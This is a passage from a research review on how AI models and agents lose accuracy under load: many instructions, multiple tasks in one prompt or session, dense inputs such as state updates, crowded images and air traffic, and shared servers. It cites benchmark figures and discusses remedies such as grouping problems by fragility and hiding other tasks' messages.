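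When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, though it then declined faster. This suggests restating rules could help. In an experiment that Kutomanov cites, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. Mittal found that compliance rose to between 90% and 100% with a reminder, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because those prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. In a fairer comparison, with one to five format rules, a reminder raised the share of fully compliant answers by only 2 to 6 points on average, and sometimes lowered it.

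### Omissions and place in the list

When models are given many instructions, their errors are mostly omissions. Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguished omitting a required word from modifying it, such as writing "accountable" instead of "accountability". At low loads, many models made both kinds of error about equally often. With 500 required words, omissions outnumbered modifications by at least four to one in every model, and by almost 35 to one in Llama 4 Scout. An omission is usually a silent failure, because a report without a required word still reads normally. To find it, the operator has to check the output against the list of instructions. A program can do this for required words, but not for a rule such as "explain the risks fairly".

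Mittal read 187 answers in which a model had completed the added task but broken a format rule it followed when it had no other task. In 55 of them, the model followed the rule in the first part but not the second. In 44, it wrote the required ending and then kept writing. Some of these cases are debatable. One prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song correctly and put the summary below it. Mittal counts this as a failure, but a human writer might well have done the same.

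In Mittal's test, compliance fell most for rules about the end of an answer, while prohibitions on certain words or on commas were mostly still followed. However, in a study by Gamage that Kutomanov cites, an agent running on Mistral Large 3 followed 73% of its prohibitions at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, though it continued to carry out every required action.

An instruction's position in the list can also affect whether a model follows it. In IFScale, models made more errors in the last third of the list than in the first, especially when the list had about 150 to 200 words. With 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was 3.4 times as high in the last third as in the first. With 300 or more, the difference shrank because the models were missing words throughout the list. Putting the most important instructions first therefore helps mainly at moderate loads. It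 may not help every model, since Kutomanov cites an experiment in which GPT-4 favoured early words and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared five positions in a file of standing rules and found no detectable difference, although the data could not rule out a small one.

### When a model does the grading

Many tests use a second model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer follows the instructions. Harada and colleagues checked this method by having GPT-4o grade answers that their program had already scored.

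| Instructions | All followed, according to the program | All followed, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

Between five and ten instructions, the success rate fell by almost two-thirds when measured by the program but by only a fifth when measured by the judge. The judge's figure fell less because it passed more bad answers as the number of instructions grew. Checking an answer against ten instructions is also a ten-part task, so the load may have made the judge less reliable, as it did the writer. A company that uses one model to check another could therefore get the most misleading reassurance when the load is highest.

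The judge in *SEQUOR* examined each rule separately and had the opposite bias. In a check on answers with known results, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers and accepted fewer than 1% of violations. Kutomanov notes that this error is about as large as the smallest declines the test found. However, such errors would make accuracy fall over a conversation only if the judge made more of them on later turns, and the published data don't show whether it did.

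### Instructions that share one text

Kutomanov's main criticism of these experiments is that instructions that share one text make the task itself harder, as already seen with the 79-character rule. A model could include 500 required words by printing the list, but IFScale rejects lists and requires a coherent report, in which every word has to fit with all the others. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list, and its reports became less coherent. Eliav's essays had a similar problem because the word-count range limited the room for required words.

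Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that tension between instructions was an important cause of the decline even when a prompt had ten or fewer. Harada and colleagues removed outright contradictions, but compatible instructions can still compete for space in a short text.

The decline is real, but the criticism makes it hard to say how much of it comes from a limit on the number of instructions a model can follow. Accuracy also fell with more rules in Kutomanov's word-replacement test, which avoids this problem. The 500-word task was also possible, since newer models included every word. For an operator, the cause often makes little difference, because real instructions usually apply to the same text too. If a model breaks at least one of 80 rules every time, someone has to check its answers whether the rules overloaded it or interfered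 with each other.

The criticism most weakens the idea that a limit measured with one kind of instruction applies to another. Arize argues that its results show very long instruction files are practical, though it accepts that including words is only a stand-in for following rules in general. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. According to Kutomanov, the best model in that test followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases. Those models are older than the ones Arize tested, but they usually broke at least one of about 12 real constraints, whereas the best models in IFScale included almost all of 100 required words.

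## Experiments with several tasks at once

When many instructions apply to one text, a model may fail because the instructions interfere with each other. Unrelated problems avoid this difficulty, since the answer to one doesn't constrain the answer to another. If a model solves ten such problems one at a time but misses some when they share a prompt, the problems themselves haven't become harder. Agents face a less orderly load, in which several unfinished jobs share one session and the agent has to resume each one.

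### Unrelated problems in one prompt

*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on seven sets of mathematics, science and programming questions. It put up to 12 questions in a prompt and rotated the order so that every question appeared in every position. On the easiest set, school word problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% whether the questions came alone or in groups. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, its score fell from 81.7% alone to an average of 52.5% in groups of two to five. Accumulated error can't explain this drop, because *REST* scored each question separately.

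A model's score on problems given one at a time did not reliably predict its score on problems given in groups. Two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output were tested both ways on the MATH500 problems. With grouping, one model's score fell from 93.0% to 66.8%, and the other's fell from 94.6% to 89.0%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Li and colleagues ran their stricter test on eight models. They used only problems that a model had solved alone three times out of three, and presented them in groups of 3, 6, 10 or 20. Because a model can get three right answers by luck, they remeasured its accuracy on single problems in fresh runs and used that as the baseline for the groups.

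Claude Opus 5 lost the about 7 points mentioned earlier when given ten questions at once from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In a second comparison, it lost only 0.9 points on groups of six drawn from the whole set. These groups were smaller, and the whole set includes questions that the model gets right only some of the time, so its score on those questions could rise as well as fall.

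Accuracy fell on every question set except two that need little reasoning. One has questions about simple facts, such as the capital of a country, and the other has yes-or-no questions that take a few steps of common sense. Grouping questions from these sets raised most models' accuracy, in one case by 6.7 points. The context window was not the limit, since the average response to ten GPQA-Diamond questions used 8% of the available tokens.

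### A shrinking share of reasoning

To see how much reasoning each problem received, Li and colleagues labelled the problems Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the models to name the label whenever they turned to a problem. They could then count the tokens between labels. If a model spends *T*(1) reasoning tokens on a problem alone, it spends roughly this many on the same problem in a group of *k*:

*T*(*k*) ≈ *T*(1) × *k*ᵐ

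The exponent *m* is negative, with a median of −0.54 across seven open models and six question sets. If the models had divided a fixed amount of reasoning among the problems, *m* would be −1. What Li and colleagues call the implicit reasoning budget therefore grows with the number of problems, but less than proportionally. At the median exponent, ten problems together get nearly three times as much reasoning as one, so each gets less than a third of what it would get alone.

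| Problems in the prompt | Tokens per problem, median model (*m* = −0.54) | Tokens per problem, Qwen3.8 27B (*m* = −0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 3,300 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 4,200 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 3,800 |

Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open model in the study, cut its reasoning much less than the others. Claude Opus 5 may have done the same. Li and colleagues did not analyse its reasoning problem by problem, but its total output per question fell by only 18% when it answered questions in groups of six, compared with a cut of about 62% predicted from the median exponent.

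A model shortens its reasoning by about the same share on every problem in a group, but the problems that take long reasoning fail far more often. Li and colleagues call these problems fragile and explain the difference by slack, meaning how much the model normally reasons relative to what the problem needs. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on an easy problem that needs only 200, and 6,000 on a hard one that needs 3,000. In a group of ten, the easy problem still gets about 290 tokens, which is enough, but the hard one gets 1,700, which is 1,300 too few.

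For any one model, the same problems kept failing in groups of different sizes and compositions. The losses per problem at one group size correlated at 0.81 with those at another. Between different models the correlation was only 0.24, although it reached 0.56 for two Qwen3 models with the same training recipe. This makes sense if a problem's fragility depends on how much reasoning a model needs to solve it, which can differ between models. A company that has identified its fragile tasks would have to do so again after changing models.

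Pan and colleagues blame overthinking. In their test, weaker models used so much of their reasoning on the first question that too little remained for the rest. Accuracy was higher on early questions than on late ones, and higher when the easy questions came first. Models trained to reason briefly also lost less accuracy when questions were grouped. In groups of nine, one such model solved 66.0% of the MATH500 problems, against 49.4% for a model of the same size that had beaten it by nearly five points on single problems. Both explanations, too much reasoning and too little, describe a model that divides its effort badly. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested also reasoned less about later problems and lost more accuracy on them, but Qwen3.8 27B did neither.

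### Cause or association

Grouping clearly causes the loss of accuracy, because the problems stayed the same. It is harder to establish that grouping lowers accuracy by shortening the reasoning.

Li and colleagues tested this by giving a model one problem at a time and stopping its reasoning at the length it had reached when the problem was in a group. Accuracy fell, most of all on problems that need long reasoning, so shorter reasoning is enough to produce this pattern of errors. But accuracy fell further than it had with grouping, probably because the model had no chance to plan a shorter solution. The test therefore can't show how much of the loss from grouping is due to shorter reasoning.

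Other results suggest that length is only part of the cause. When given six MATH500 problems at once, Qwen3 8B cut its output per problem by 49% and lost 0.3 points of accuracy, while a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output cut its output by 30% and lost 23.2 points. Li and colleagues also compared OLMo 3 7B at three successive stages of training. All three versions shortened their reasoning at similar rates, but the last one lost much less accuracy. Some models also skip problems, which was one of the two main kinds of error that DeepSeek-R1 made in *REST*.

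*Reasoning Shift* offers evidence for the idea of slack. When a prompt contained two problems, Gemini 3 Flash shortened its reasoning by about 40% on both GPQA-Diamond and a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Its accuracy hardly changed on GPQA-Diamond (89.6% to 89.4%) but fell from 82.8% to 67.0% on the olympiad problems.

In the same study, the researchers also tried to restore the missing reasoning, but with irrelevant text as the load instead of extra tasks. Gemma 4 31B solved 72.7% of the olympiad problems alone and 67.0% after a long extract from Shakespeare. They then added a sentence telling the model to check everything again, which made it keep reasoning. Accuracy rose to 68.3% with the extract still in the prompt. It reached 71.8% when they removed the extract and had the model continue from the same unfinished reasoning, partly because the model then checked its work for longer.

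In another experiment, the researchers retrained a version of OLMo 3 7B on examples that contained irrelevant text, until its reasoning stayed close to full length. After 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 94.5% to 89.1% before the retraining and from 96.1% to 89.8% after it, so restoring the length of the reasoning did not reduce the drop in accuracy. A crowded prompt seems to make reasoning less effective as well as shorter. If extra tasks act in the same way, a higher effort setting will recover only part of the loss.

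### Grouping problems by fragility

A user can avoid most of the accuracy loss by choosing which problems to combine. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy each problem lost at each group size, then put the problems that lost little into large groups and left the others in small groups or alone. This helped on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Alone | Random groups of six | Grouped by fragility | Tokens saved by fragility grouping |
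|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | 57.9% | 54% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | 49.6% | 40% |

Across seven question sets, the method used 43% fewer tokens than solving every problem alone, with about the same accuracy. On the eighth, a set of competition problems, almost every problem was fragile and had to be solved alone. So the method works mostly by solving separately the problems that grouping would harm.

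The approach also depends on measurements made in advance, with ten attempts per problem at every group size for the open models, which is worthwhile only for work that recurs. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict fragility from a problem's wording. For the open models, this kept accuracy close to the level for single problems and still saved tokens on most sets, but for Claude Opus 5, accuracy fell by 2.0 points and almost no tokens were saved. Someone without measurements is better off giving each hard problem its own prompt.

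### Returning to an unfinished task

Coding agents often have to leave one job for another and come back to it. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 200 coding tasks from the histories of 19 Python projects. Each task starts with a description, and further requirements follow in later requests. The agent does each task in two separate sessions. In the first, it receives only that task's requests. In the second, it receives the same requests in the same order, but with requests from four other unfinished tasks in the same project in between. A typical session of the second kind has 22 requests, and the agent returns to the main task three times. Every task has its own copy of the code, so work on one can't overwrite another, but all of them share one conversation. Hidden tests then check only the main task.

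| Model | Solved without switching | Solved with switching | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 |

All seven agents scored lower when switching between tasks, by 11.5 points on average. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 49.0% and 48.0% without switching and 43.0% and 34.5% with it, so the gap between them grew from 1 point to 8.5. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so chance may explain some of the differences between agents. The two models also ran in different coding software. Still, a company choosing between them could not have predicted the larger gap from their scores without switching.

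The switched conversations were also much longer. After the interruptions, work on the main task alone used 1.4 to 3.0 times as many tokens as the whole uninterrupted session, probably because the agents kept processing the history of the other tasks. Chang and colleagues did not test an equally long conversation about a single task, so the 11.5 points include the effects of both several tasks and a longer input.

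Two errors recurred in the sessions that Chang and colleagues read. In the first, the agent loses part of what it has already learned about the task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was working on Click, a library for command-line programs, and had to stop the library from treating yes-or-no options like other options. After an interruption, it had to extend this rule to values that a function computes. Its new code handled yes-or-no options correctly, but it left an older line that still converted them. It failed four of the seven tests of the new behaviour, whereas it passed all seven when it wasn't interrupted. An operator who relied on the agent's own checks would have missed this failure, because those checks passed, as did all 732 tests of existing behaviour.

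In the second error, the model mixes other tasks into the current one. GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the right copy of Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, and made the intended repair. But when it had to submit, it inspected the changes in all five copies and produced no usable submission. This error is easier to notice than the first because the result is missing.

Chang and colleagues then built a module that addresses both errors. One part selects the messages that belong to the current task and hides most of the others. The second keeps a short record of each task's requirements, progress and remaining work. They tested the module in one coding program, OpenCode, with two models. Under switching, selecting messages raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 31.5% to 42.5%, and adding the record raised it to 47.0%. GLM-5.3 went from 43.0% to 46.5% and then to 48.5%.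 Both models ended within a point of their scores without switching. Most of the gain came from hiding the other tasks' messages, which makes the conversation both shorter and less confusing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shorter length or the reduced confusion matters more.

### Many tasks and limited time

With dozens of tasks, an agent can also run out of time. In *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate office programs through the screen, as a person would. Each session combined 12 to 46 tasks. As the number of tasks rose, one agent's completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7%, and the rates of two others also fell by about half. Jaye and colleagues describe four causes: the context fills up, the agent confuses information from different tasks, some tasks have to wait for others, and the agent has to keep deciding what to do next.

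The figures are weak evidence for any of these causes, because they amount to about two completed tasks out of 12 and four out of 46. Every session also had the same six-hour limit, which allowed 30 minutes per task at the lowest load and less than eight at the highest. Jaye and colleagues' proposed remedy includes summaries, stored notes and separate sub-agents for complex operations. It raised the first agent's completion rate at 46 tasks from 8.7% to 16.3%. But when they added the parts one by one to another agent, the largest gain came from showing it examples of earlier successes, which has little to do with keeping tasks separate.

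*AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence about where the losses arise. In this test, 10 or 20 computing tasks arrive over time on one small machine, and the agent decides when to start each and whether to give it to a sub-agent. Compared with doing each task alone, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.8 points with 10 tasks and 13.0 with 20. Four other systems lost between 6.3 and 25.1 points with 10 tasks, and between 15.7 and 22.7 with 20. The sets of 20 also include tasks that need more computing power, so the number of tasks isn't the only difference.

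Most of the loss with twenty tasks came from work that the agents never started, did not finish, or finished only after exceeding the machine's memory limit, for which they got no credit. Tasks that they completed normally accounted for at most 1.3 points of the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on one task at a time and never started 48% of them. Doing all twenty would have taken it about ten hours, and it had four. This leaves the operator with a backlog, in which the finished work is about as good as usual but someone has to compare the results with the list of requests to notice what is missing.

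### Dividing the work among sub-agents

Sub-agents seem to offer a way to avoid overload, because each can start with a fresh conversation and a single task. Li and colleagues recommend them for steps that need long reasoning. But the main agent then has to divide the work, keep track of it and combine the results.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested three coding agents on 354 tasks with and without sub-agents. Depending on the agent, using sub-agents changed the share of tasks solved by −11.9 to +2.3 points and multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31. Sub-agents did the most harm on small jobs. Out of 100 bug fixes, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 completed 83 without them and 59 with them. Results on larger jobs were mixed. On tasks that required writing a whole software project from a description, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 57.7% with sub-agents and 34.6% without,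 though there were only 26 of these tasks. Kimi Code did worse with sub-agents on the same tasks.

One run shows how the supervising agent itself can fail. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17 minutes, the supervising agent divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents. It assumed they had two hours and waited for all of them to finish. By the deadline, two had reported back, the supervising agent had not checked or combined anything, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Five other sub-agents had already saved their code, so the supervising agent could have begun testing that code instead of waiting for the whole batch.

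Adding agents also doesn't add reasoning when the computing budget is fixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that each agent's share of that budget becomes too small beyond three or four agents. In the simulated plans of *OrchBench* (2026), quality depended much more on whether information passed successfully between agents than on how many there were. More agents helped mainly when the work was too large for one context window.

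*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with no significant loss of quality as the number of agents rose from 64 to 256. But the tasks were simple, the agents organised themselves, and at 256 about 45% of them chose to stay idle. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many busy sub-agents one main agent can supervise. Setting a load limit for supervision would require a study that fixes the work and varies only the number of sub-agents under a current frontier model, and none of these studies does that.

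Until someone measures such a limit, a simple cap may work nearly as well as letting the agent decide how many tasks to run. Zhu and colleagues tested a rule that always kept exactly two tasks running, whatever the tasks were. With both ten and twenty tasks, it came within four points of the best policy that let the agent manage its own workload.

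## Experiments with dense inputs: many objects, records or aircraft

Density is the number of things a system must track per unit of input, such as patients per page of a log, people per camera image or aircraft per sector of airspace. It can rise while the input stays the same size. In dense text, a system can confuse similar entries. In crowded images, people and objects hide one another, and in crowded airspace an aircraft that turns away from one neighbour may fly towards another.

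### Values that change

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave language models a long stream of updates to 46 named variables (keys) and asked for the last value of certain keys. The key "visual art" might receive the value "Braque", later "Pollock" and finally "seascape", with updates to other keys in between. In one experiment, every prompt contained the same number of updates to all 46 keys, and only the number of keys the model had to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two keys to less than 5% with 46. The score counts each key separately and would have stayed level if errors were independent, so the fall is excess degradation.

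The text in this experiment was equally dense throughout, and only the number of tracked keys grew. In a companion experiment, the prompt contained only the tracked keys, so it got longer as their number rose. The accuracy curves were nearly the same, which suggests that the untracked keys did little harm. The order of the updates mattered more. Accuracy fell gradually when Wang and Sun shuffled the updates, but when the updates came in a fixed sequence, it stayed near perfect up to a certain load and then dropped almost to zero.

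These models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. As the number of values per key rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than the rest, scoring 170 out of a maximum of about 188 on a measure that summarizes accuracy across the whole range, against 99 for GPT-5 and 22 for o1.

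More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. The most common error was to return an earlier value of the right key, such as a blood pressure reading from two hours ago, which looks plausible. With 200 or more values per key, individual runs tended to score either above 85% or below 5%, so a few good runs at that load don't guarantee that the next one will be good.

Adding values per key also makes the prompt longer, so Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, compared prompts of equal length with and without repeated updates. GPT-4o answered every 320-line prompt correctly when no value had been replaced, but made errors when the variable had 64 old values. The strongest models can now handle this simple version of the task. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no errors.

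Guo and colleagues then gave models logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 slots in a warehouse, and asked what a slot contained at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 of 40 questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9. Nine of Opus's misses were due to responses reaching the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave only the final state.

These operations depend on one another, so a single error can make the answer wrong. A model that handled 99.9% of steps correctly would complete all 2,048 without error only 13% of the time. Not every step affects every answer, but accumulated error could still explain much of the loss. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that frontier models did well on simple kinds of tracking but fell to chance on harder kinds with inputs of 10,000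 to 64,000 tokens.

In the simpler task, the models still held the current value even when they answered with an old one. Guo and colleagues trained a small classifier to read Qwen2.5-7B's internal state, and on these errors it gave the current value an average probability of about 85%. The old values seem to cause errors because of the attention they receive in total. For example, if the current value's attention score were 3 points higher than each old value's, it would get about 20 times the weight of any one of them. With four old values, it would get 83% of the weight divided among all the values, but with 64 it would get only 24%. When Guo and colleagues redirected attention to the current value, most of these errors disappeared, which is good evidence that attention helps to cause them.

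### Facts that stay the same

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, used a test without updates. The prompt contains a list of paired names and tasks, followed by unrelated text and a question about which task belongs to one of the names. Across 29 open models, the limit ranged from 3 to 24 pairs.

Neither figure is strong evidence about current frontier models. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, many of the models dated from before 2023, and three models reached 24, the highest limit the test could register. The limit is also the point where accuracy has fallen halfway to chance. A model that started at 95% would be at about 50% there, so an operator would have to stay well below it. The measured limit also depends on the method. OPT-1.3B, a small model, had a limit of 10 in the first set of measurements and 38 in a second.

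In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with 10 to 7,000 facts about drugs in its prompt, even though 7,000 nearly filled its context window. It also answered every question correctly with 1,000 deliberately confusable facts. Zahn and Chana had expected accuracy to fall as they added facts. But each question asked for one fact with a unique label, and no facts changed. The number of records in a prompt is therefore a poor measure of load unless we also know how many of them change and how many are needed for the answer.

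Relations between facts also add to the load. In *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2 had to recover a network of connections from a text. They did worse when the text contained more connections, even when it was short. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that human readers' accuracy on one task also fell, from 87.2% to 65.0%, as stories gained more characters and relations. A person who takes over from an overloaded model may need notes or a summary to do better.

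### Tables and dense instructions

*MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of table tasks, tested whether models could retrieve a fact planted in one cell of a large table. GPT-4o scored 0.81 with 50 rows and 5 columns, and 0.43 with 5 rows and 50 columns, although both tables have 250 cells.

All the tables in the test had at least 50 rows and 50 columns, and the fact's position varied. Kutomanov takes these figures to describe tables of two shapes, but they may instead describe a fact in row 50, column 5, and a fact in row 5, column 50. Either way, GPT-4o had more trouble with columns than with rows. This is probably because a table is converted to text one row at a time, so the model has to count along the row to match a cell with its heading. JSON, which repeats the heading next to each value, helped models that don't reason before answering. Among newer models, GPT-5 scored 0.920 on this task, while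 GPT-5-Chat, a version built for conversation, scored 0.546.

Kutomanov's own test varies density by changing the share of words in a text that the model has to replace. A newer analysis of seven models separately counts how often a model loses its place in the text. Having to replace every word, rather than the smallest share tested, multiplied the odds of this by between 100 and 5.7 trillion. The upper figure comes from a fitted statistical model and should not be taken literally. Losing the place is worse than getting one word wrong because it can misalign everything that follows.

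### Counting objects in images

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can now count many more objects than they could a few years ago, but their limits vary widely. GPT-4o could hardly count beyond five, according to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025). *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports each model's counting range, using a threshold of 80% exact answers. The range was about 150 dots for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 7 objects for GPT-5 mini. Beyond their range, the Gemini models usually undercounted.

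Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have equal estimates, but the 95% interval runs from 100 to 200 dots for Flash and from 50 to 200 for Pro, so a cautious operator would treat them differently. Reasoning extends the range but takes more time. GPT-5 mini's range shrank from 7 to 2 with reasoning turned off. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used about 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, but 3,146 for 150 dots.

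Real objects overlap, which makes them harder to count than dots. In *HoloCount* (2026), nearly all models did well on simple counting, often scoring above 85%, but all of them were weak on dense scenes, where they systematically undercounted. The proposed explanation is that the image encoder can't separate overlapping objects.

*Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that vision-language models often match specialised counting programs when told to locate each object before counting, but that they overestimate how certain their counts are. An operator should therefore ask for marked positions instead of just a number, since a person can check the marks against the picture.

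### Crowds and merged detections

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) distinguishes environmental occlusion, where an object such as a parked car partly hides a person, from crowd occlusion, where other pedestrians do. Crowd occlusion becomes more common as people stand closer together. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows examples in which a standard detector's response to several neighbouring people merges into a single blob. These examples serve to promote a new detector, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

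A detector can also find two people and then discard one of the detections. Detectors often propose several boxes for the same person, so most designs need a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression, as *CrowdQuery* (2025) explains. This step keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold. In a crowd, the deleted box may belong to a different person.

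The overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For two equal boxes of width *w* side by side, with their centres a distance *d* apart, the overlap is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). If two people's boxes are each 0.7 metres wide, a threshold of 0.3 deletes one of the boxes when their centres are less than about 38 centimetres apart, and a threshold of 0.7 deletes one only when they are less than about 12 centimetres apart.

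*Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) tested these thresholds on a roadside lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Raising the pedestrian threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the overall detection score from 0.075 to 0.430 on a scale of 0 to 1. Turning the clean-up off lowered the score to 0.038, presumably because duplicate boxes then counted as extra people. The size of the gain calls for some caution because, if the score is a plain average over pedestrians, vehicles and trucks, a change to pedestrians alone could add at most 0.333, less than the reported rise of 0.354.

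An operator who sees one box where two people are standing is not told that the software deleted the other box. These results show how crowding causes such silent failures, but not how dense a crowd has to be before they become common. To find that density, a developer would have to plot missed people against people per square metre, with distance and lighting held fixed.

### Chains of conflicts in air traffic

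In air traffic control, *n* aircraft form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could come too close, so doubling traffic from 10 aircraft to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. The system's own decisions can add to this load, because turning one aircraft to resolve a conflict can put it in the path of a third.

Conflicts can multiply rapidly when avoidance manoeuvres cause new ones. If each manoeuvre causes *r* new conflicts on average, one original conflict leads to an average total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below one. The total is 1.25 when *r* is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. At *r* = 1, the sum grows without limit.

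A developer could estimate *r* by simulating the same traffic twice, first with aircraft ignoring each other and then with the system making them manoeuvre. If the first run produces *C*₀ conflicts and the second *C*₁, then *r* = 1 − *C*₀/*C*₁. Repeating this at several densities shows how fast *r* rises and roughly where it would reach one. The estimate assumes that later conflicts in a chain cause as many new ones as the first did. It also ignores that aircraft eventually leave the sector, so it works better as a warning than as an exact limit.

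*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rules-based agent designed to find such chains before they happen. Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic, picks a predicted conflict and tries a standard solution, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes. Then it simulates the whole airspace again. If the change causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another option. It issues instructions only when the plan keeps all aircraft apart, even if pilots respond late or radio contact is lost for 15 minutes.

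This search can grow quickly. With five options per conflict, a chain of three conflicts has 125 combinations and a chain of six has 15,625. Mallard rules out many of them and limits how deep it searches, so in dense traffic it might fail to find a safe plan in time. A person can notice a late or missing answer but may have little time to act. So far Mallard has resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios.

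### The NATS assessment

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two other agents an adapted version of the practical exams for trainee controllers at NATS, the British air traffic control company. Neither agent is a language model. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews, while Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient routes. In each round, an agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises. Instructors graded each exercise, and a certified assessor gave the overall result.

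| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

The failing safety grades were not caused by aircraft getting too close. The assessor's comments on Falcon record no loss of separation. Those on Hawk say it kept aircraft apart throughout, but gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. This standard also helps a person who has to take over when the agent stops working. If traffic is already safe, that person has time to understand the situation, but if the agent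 was planning to turn an aircraft two minutes later, they have an urgent problem to solve.

Carvell and colleagues did not vary the traffic level as a separate factor or report grades by number of aircraft. Their list of skills includes staying focused as traffic changes, but the results don't show at what density either agent would start to fail. Human-controlled sectors have declared capacities, which cap the traffic they accept, and an AI controller would need a measured limit of its own. Repeating the exercise with more and more aircraft could establish that limit.

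### Crowding and its remedies

In all three fields, counting the items leaves out much of the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could look up any of 7,000 distinct facts, while 64 old values of a single variable were enough to cause errors in GPT-4o. Ten people in a doorway can be harder to detect than fifty spread across a square, and twenty aircraft in separate lanes may need less attention than five on crossing routes. A useful load limit therefore has to state how similar or close together the items are.

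The remedies, however, depend on the input. A text still contains all the information, so ordinary software can keep a table of current values and give the model only that. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors when they received the final state this way. If a person is completely hidden in an image, the system needs another camera angle or a later frame to find them. In air traffic, the load can keep growing after new arrivals stop, because resolving one conflict may create another. The operator has to limit traffic before such a chain starts, since a person who takes over partway through has to handle both the crowded airspace and the manoeuvres already under way.

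## Tests of servers under many concurrent requests

In the experiments so far, the load came from the work that one user gave a system. A model on a shared server also handles other people's requests, which the user can't see or limit. These requests often change the wording of an answer and can delay it badly. There is much less evidence that they make answers worse, unless the provider switches to a way of answering that uses less compute when demand is high.

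### How other requests change an answer

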